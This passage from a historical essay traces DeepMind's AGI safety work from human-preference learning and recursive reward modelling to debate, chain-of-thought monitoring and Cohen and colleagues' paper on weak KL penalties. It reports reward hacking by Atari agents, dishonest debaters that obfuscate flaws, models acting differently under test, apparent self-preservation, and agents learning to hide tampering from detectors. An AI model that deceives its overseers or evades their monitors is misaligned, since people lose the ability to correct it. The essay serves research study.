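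The theory fits the training process better, so it is reasonable to use incentive diagrams when designing training, as Farquhar and colleagues did for MONA. The diagrams give less protection after training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose developers have given it a "character" might pursue reward hacks that its RL training never directly encouraged, and a better training objective would not remove those.

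## Human feedback, language models and a wider hiring pool, 2017–2026

The safety team began moving from proving theorems to training neural networks well before it worked on language models. Jan Leike spent his doctorate proving what AIXI can and cannot do, and by 2017 he was helping to train a simulated robot to do backflips.

### From proofs to experiments

In December 2019, Leike told the Future of Life Institute why he had moved from AIXI to deep reinforcement learning (RL), which trains neural networks by reward. He had turned to AIXI when nobody knew how AGI might be built. After DeepMind's network learned to play Atari games from the screen and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he concluded that deep RL was worth working on directly.

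His mathematical tools didn't fit it. He would have liked a bound on how much experience a network of a given size needs before it learns a good policy. Such bounds exist for small Markov decision processes where the agent keeps a table of values. They break down once the agent estimates many values with one shared formula, and Leike mentioned that two states are enough to show this. In a standard textbook example, every reward is 0, so both states are worth 0. The learner estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$, and each move from the first to the second changes $w$ as follows:

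$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(\gamma \cdot 2w - w)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08. If the learner updates only on this move, an initial error of 1 grows to about 2,200 after a hundred updates. Neural networks are much harder to analyse than this formula, yet deep RL often works in practice.

Leike thought he could either try to develop the missing theory, which many able people had attempted, or run experiments. He said that as a theorist he had made the mistake of getting lost in technical details that matter for publishing a paper on AIXI but don't carry over to other systems. He still valued AIXI for its picture of an advanced agent as something that learns a model of the world and plans with it.

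Another reason was that he wanted to be part of whatever project built AGI and to know its technology in detail, because he didn't believe that anyone could add safety at the end or settle it with theoretical advice about algorithms. Not all of his colleagues made the same choice. Tom Everitt, for instance, continued to prove theorems about incentives.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The best-known early experiment was a joint project with OpenAI. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip but easy to recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents from judgements of this kind. Three processes run at the same time:

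1. The agent acts, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more reward. The reward comes from a second network, the reward predictor.
2. A program picks pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person watches both and says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. The reward predictor learns from all the comparisons collected so far.

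The third step treats a clip's total predicted reward like a chess player's rating. If $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp\sum \hat r_1}{\exp\sum \hat r_1 + \exp\sum \hat r_2}$$

where each sum runs over the moments of one clip. If the totals are 3 and 2, the predicted probability is 73%. When the person then picks clip 2, training lowers the rewards predicted for what happens in clip 1 and raises those for clip 2. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which brings the 73% down to 71% and keeps a single slip from counting too heavily.

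To save human effort, they usually trained three predictors on different samples of the comparisons and asked people about the clips on which the three disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as RL with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning on most games, as good as ordinary RL on some |
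| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| A two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, but confused by changes of background |

A typical comparison took three to five seconds, so each robotics or Atari task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so reducing the number of comparisons further would save little.

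Human feedback sometimes worked better than the game's own score. In Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent did better than a comparable one trained on the score. In Q\*bert, however, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the three new behaviours, so the experiments show that the method can work but not how reliably.

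Training from human feedback failed when people gave it only at the start. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. In another Atari game, Hero, an agent learned to stand close to a spider, fire, and turn away so that the shot missed. It did this repeatedly because the reward predictor rewarded shots that seemed about to hit. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that neural networks are bad at recognising their own uncertainty, so the predictor kept assigning rewards to behaviour unlike anything people had rated.

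This is an instance, in a trained system, of the corrupt reward problem that Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors formalised in the same year. The predicted reward corresponds to their observed reward, and the person's judgement to their true reward. In Hero, a person who keeps watching and marks the trick down provides the independent evidence that their theory requires.

### Helpers for the people who judge

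This method works only if the person can tell good behaviour from bad. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to extend it to tasks that people can't judge unaided. The paper defined the agent alignment problem as how to create agents that behave as the user intends. Three of its six authors, Leike, Everitt and Legg, had been Hutter's doctoral students.

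The plan assumes that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Computer scientists widely believe something similar about puzzles. For example, known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, but a proposed route is quick to check. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging the answer can be as hard as giving it. Leike and colleagues wrote that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

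Recursive reward modelling uses trained agents to help people evaluate other agents. People first train an agent $A_1$ on a task they can judge, then use its help to judge a second agent, $A_2$, on a harder task, and so on. In an example Leike gave in 2019, an agent designs a computer chip so complex that no expert could understand the whole plan. One helper agent reports on the chip's speed and another on how hot it will get, and a person judges the design from their reports. If the heat report is itself too hard to check, further helpers assess it, and this continues until the tasks are ones people can judge directly. A single reward model then learns to predict the final verdict, so that the person and the helpers don't have to evaluate everything the main agent does.

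Mistakes could accumulate from one level to the next. If a verdict depends on ten reports, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 18% of verdicts will rely on at least one wrong report. Leike and colleagues suggested training some agents to look for others' errors, but didn't know whether this would be enough. In 2019 Leike said that the recursive part existed only as an idea. Few tasks were suitable for testing it, because they had to be too hard for people to judge but easy enough for the agents of the time. He also doubted that the method would suit moral philosophy, where there is little firm evidence to train the lowest helpers on.

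Later research has made the second assumption look less secure. Some of it concerns debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes how a dishonest debater can break an easy problem into many hard parts to hide which part contains the flaw, making the explanation harder to check than the original question. In prover-estimator debate, a partial remedy, the opponent gives a probability for each part instead of picking out the false one. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, which it cannot do because of its own obfuscation.

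Even honest help from an AI system can lead people to wrong judgments. When human raters checked facts in AI answers, evidence found by an AI system helped them a lot. But when they also saw the system's reasoning and confidence, they could trust it too much, and their accuracy fell. Researchers therefore need to test with real people what an AI system should show human raters.

### What the new method kept

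Leike and colleagues still described alignment as a problem for an agent that acts in steps and whose policy depends on the whole history, as AIXI's does. They also gave a short proof in the style of the earlier theory. Let $H$ be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as the user wishes. If $H$ isn't empty, some reward function makes every optimal policy behave that way, for example one that gives a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to $H$. The proof is almost trivial, and as they acknowledged, it doesn't show that a network could represent such a function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

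It was meant to justify an ambitious hope. Leike and colleagues wanted one learned reward function to stop agents from resisting off switches, causing side effects and tampering, because people dislike all three and could teach a reward model to penalise them.

The plan includes two earlier results. One is the defence against tampering in which an agent judges its own plans by its current reward function. The other is that AIXI doesn't explore enough, which supports a warning that a correct reward function doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

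Work on human feedback and language models no longer uses the prior over all computable environments, and it lacks the earlier theory's guarantees. Leike and colleagues admitted a "dire lack" of guarantees for the usual deep networks and training techniques. They wanted enough evidence to say with confidence that new systems were better aligned than existing ones, and they listed theoretical guarantees as one source of trust, along with design choices, testing, interpretability and formal verification.

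They also kept the focus on agents that act in the world. In 2019 Leike contrasted this with the work at OpenAI and at Ought, a research non-profit, where people were thinking more about systems that answer questions. However, the method became famous through language models. In 2022 OpenAI used human comparisons to train the models behind ChatGPT, and Leike, by then at OpenAI, was one of the researchers. Companies later built agents on top of such models, so Leike was also right that people would want agents.

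### Three categories and three subteams

Leike and colleagues had divided safety problems into specification and robustness in their gridworlds paper. In 2018 Pedro Ortega and others on the team added a third category, assurance. Specification means getting a system to do what people want, and robustness means keeping it working when conditions change or someone attacks it. Assurance means finding out how safe a system is, through testing, interpretability and monitoring. A dishwashing robot has a specification problem if it dirties clean plates to earn more reward, a robustness problem if it breaks plates in any kitchen but the one it trained in, and an assurance problem if its owner can't tell in advance whether it will do either.

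The scheme spread beyond DeepMind. Rudner and Toner used its three categories in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of papers for a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

By December 2019 the technical AGI safety team had roughly three subteams, as Leike described it:

- The incentive theory subteam modelled what agents would have reason to do in different situations.
- The agent analysis subteam studied DeepMind's best agents, both from their behaviour and from inside their networks, to find out how they made decisions.
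- The agent alignment subteam, which Leike led, worked on scaling up reward modelling.

Only incentive theory directly continued the earlier theoretical work. Other groups at DeepMind worked on attacks against neural networks, formal verification and fairness. Leike compared the whole effort to a portfolio, because nobody knew which approach would succeed.

By 2022 the AGI safety work included two subteams. The Alignment Team ran many small projects at once, while the Scalable Alignment Team tried the most promising approaches on the largest language models, chiefly by getting models to criticise their own answers. By 2025 the two had merged into one group organised around alignment research and Frontier Safety, which develops and applies Google's rules for assessing dangerous capabilities.

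### What the team asked of applicants

The team's statements to applicants changed along with its work.

| Year | Research scientists | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A doctorate in machine learning, or equivalent | A master's degree in machine learning, or practical experience of training deep networks |
| 2022 | A background in machine learning or, for some posts, cognitive science, with a doctorate or comparable research skill | No doctorate needed, and no machine learning for software engineers |
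| 2025 | A doctorate or comparable research skill | No doctorate needed, with strong programmers who had some machine learning welcome |

Cognitive science is the most telling addition, because once human judgement had become part of the training signal, the team needed people who could run experiments on how humans judge, even if they had never trained a network. The 2022 advert also gave a rough test for research engineers, the ability to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. In the 2025 round, the team initially looked mainly for engineers.

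None of these lists mentions AIXI or any other theory of ideal agents. In both 2022 and 2025, the team told applicants that they didn't need to have read hundreds of papers and blog posts on alignment. But interviewers might ask a deliberately vague question, such as whether an AI assistant that found out about its own training would try to interfere with it, to see how a candidate reasoned about a system that nobody had built. A universal-AI theorist would have had plenty of practice at this kind of reasoning, but so would many philosophers and computer scientists.

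Growth alone would have forced the team to recruit more widely, because Hutter had supervised far too few students to fill its new posts. According to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, to between 30 and 50 people depending on who is counted. Those figures imply that it had 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. The team was still short of people in 2025, when it guessed that a modest percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same increase in computing power.

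### People with other training

Four of the later arrivals did much to change the team's direction.

| Person | At DeepMind by | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | 2020 | AI safety through debate, at OpenAI |
| Rohin Shah | 2021 | Doctorate at Berkeley on learning what people want |
| Neel Nanda | 2023 | Mathematics at Cambridge, then interpretability at Anthropic |
| Anca Dragan | 2024 | Robotics, as a professor at Berkeley |

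Their training differed from that of Hutter's students, but some of them knew the older questions well. Dragan had co-written "The Off-Switch Game" and the original paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Shah came from the same Berkeley community. Even Nanda had a link to universal artificial intelligence through a theoretical paper on imitation learning that he wrote with Michael Cohen and Hutter before he joined. Leike and colleagues had supported recursive reward modelling with a comparison to computational complexity from Irving's 2018 work on debate. Irving later left for the British government's AI safety institute.

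By early 2025 Dragan, Shah, Dave Orr and Allan Dafoe, who came from AI governance, led the group. Shane Legg was its executive sponsor, so a student of Hutter's was still responsible for it at the executive level, but he no longer ran its research day to day.

### Where the early members went

Leike left for OpenAI in early 2021 and led its alignment work. In 2023 he began co-leading a new OpenAI team that aimed to control systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic the same month.

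Hutter joined DeepMind in 2019, after most of his students' early safety papers had been published. He has continued to work on foundations there. In 2024 he, Orseau, Joel Veness and others published *Learning Universal Predictors*, about training neural networks on the output of random programs so that they approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Orseau has also continued to publish on search algorithms.

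*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the team's main statement of strategy, has thirty authors, including Everitt, Krakovna and Legg but not Orseau, Ortega or Hutter. Everitt continued his work on causal models and incentives, while Krakovna moved towards testing whether language models can hide what they are doing from their overseers. Hutter's former students made up three of the six authors on the 2018 plan for reward modelling, but only two of the thirty in 2025. The 2025 list also includes people from security and policy, which exaggerates the fall in their share but does not fully explain it.

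In a talk, *System Two Safety*, Legg argued that a safe agent needs a good model of the world, sound reasoning and a clear specification of the values and ethics it should follow. The first two are capabilities, so he regards capability and safety as closely intertwined. The three requirements still correspond to AIXI's predictor, planner and reward, but AIXI takes the reward as given, whereas Legg treats the choice of values as part of making the agent safe.

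### The agenda in 2025 and 2026

Shah and colleagues divide the risks of AI into four areas and concentrate on misuse, in which a person uses a system to do harm, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. Their first line of defence against misalignment is to train the model well, with AI systems helping people supervise it. The second is to limit the damage if training fails, by monitoring the model and restricting its access to other systems, as a security department would with an untrusted employee.

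Their reasons for this choice amount to an argument against the strategy of universal artificial intelligence. They accept that some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees. But they think it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030, and doubt the guarantees would be ready by then. They also assume that general capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort behind them. If so, researchers can test their methods at each stage and don't need a defence against an arbitrarily capable system.

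The theorists had instead started from the limit of perfect rationality. Analysis of that limit can wait if progress is continuous, because people will encounter weaker systems first and learn from them. But if there is a large jump, experiments on earlier systems could be misleading, and that analysis might be all anyone had. Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at non-physical tasks, and leave new risks from superintelligence to future work. According to *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead.

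Many of the early topics survive in some form, though often with another name and other methods.

| Topic in 2016–2019 | Nearest work in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interruption and off switches | Monitoring and access control, and studies of apparent self-preservation |
| Corrupt rewards and tampering | Better supervision during training, and short-sighted training with MONA |
| Recursive reward modelling | Debate and other AI help for human supervisors |
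| The absent supervisor | Realistic tests of whether a model commits sabotage when given an opening |
| Incentive diagrams | A research area called Causal Alignment |
| Side effects | No separate project in the July 2026 summary |
| Self-modification | Some kinds of recursive improvement, with goal drift left for later |

In the 2017 absent-supervisor grid, an agent had a reason to misbehave when nobody was watching. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini, Google's family of language models, by contrast sometimes behaved worse when it recognised that it was being tested, because it took the exercise for a test of strategic skill. In another investigation, apparent self-preservation turned out to come from ambiguous instructions. A causal diagram of the test would not reveal either explanation, since both depend on how the model interpreted the situation.

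Interpreting models has therefore become a large part of the work. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Critics objected that this text often misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar reply that this tends to happen on easy tasks, which the model could do without writing anything. On a hard task, they argue, the model needs the text to work out the solution, so the text must contain relevant information. Complicated sabotage would be a hard task, so a monitor that reads the text should have a chance of noticing it. The argument doesn't guarantee that people will understand the text. That depends on models continuing to reason in ordinary language, and the team is preparing other safeguards in case they stop.

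The early theorists saw it as an advantage that they did not need to look inside an agent. But researchers using either approach recognise at least one common danger. Shah and colleagues advise caution about using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, since the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. An agent in REALab did this when it trained against a tampering detector.

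By July 2026 the group had moved still closer to Google's products. For years it had avoided working on Gemini's day-to-day problems, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. Shah and Farquhar now think current models resemble the ones that may soon speed up AI research, so progress on aligning current models could carry over. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah called catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He thought it was harder to get safety work implemented inside a company with competing demands than to decide what work to do.

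Causal Alignment is the clearest remnant of the theoretical programme. It is one of seven areas in the 2026 summary, whereas incentive theory was one of three subteams in 2019. The group proved the 2025 theorem on world models and has tried to measure how goal-directed language models are. It also hopes to infer agents' beliefs, goals and intentions from experiments on their behaviour.

### Universal agents and language models

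Research on the safety of universal agents has continued, mostly outside this team. In 2024, Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt published a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which covers safety along with the theory. Hutter has also argued for the approach in a talk called "ASI Safety via AIXI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

The work with the most direct bearing on language models is *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2025. It examines a common safeguard. When developers train a language model by RL, they often penalise it for moving away from a base model that imitates human text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the base model $b$,

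$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \mathbf{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log_2 \frac{\pi(x)}{b(x)}\right]$$

measured here in bits. If the base model gives some course of action a probability of 1/1000 and the trained agent is certain to take it, the penalty is about 10 bits.

Suppose the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs many hypotheses about how a trusted person behaves. Under one hypothesis, the person acts exactly as in the records until some unprecedented event, then does one simple thing forever. The records provide no evidence against this, because the event isn't in them. If the hypothesis has a weight of 1/1000, an agent that follows it incurs a total penalty of at most about 10 bits, however long it continues. After a few repetitions the imitator expects more of the same, so further repetitions add almost nothing to the penalty. This bound comes from the domination property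 that allows AIXI to learn, but here it makes the safeguard weak. A 10-bit penalty won't prevent the simple behaviour if it earns a great deal of reward, and a universal prior favours simple hypotheses.

Cohen and his co-authors suggest a stricter rule, "don't do anything I mightn't do", under which the agent avoids anything the trusted person might plausibly not have done. They concede that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and took the results as evidence that the theory may be relevant in practice.

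People who value the theory can cite this paper as an example of its usefulness. The paper identifies a possible flaw in a method that companies already use, before any system is capable enough to exploit it fully. Tests on today's models might never have suggested this flaw. In 2019, long after he had stopped proving results about AIXI, Leike still found it useful for thinking about where the field was heading.

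The theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, and a trained network may respond to unprecedented events quite differently. The weight of 1/1000 is hypothetical, and for a universal prior the true figure would depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to set the size of a penalty. But it does suggest putting a language model in situations unlike any in its training data and measuring how small a penalty it can incur by switching to simple, highly rewarded behaviour.
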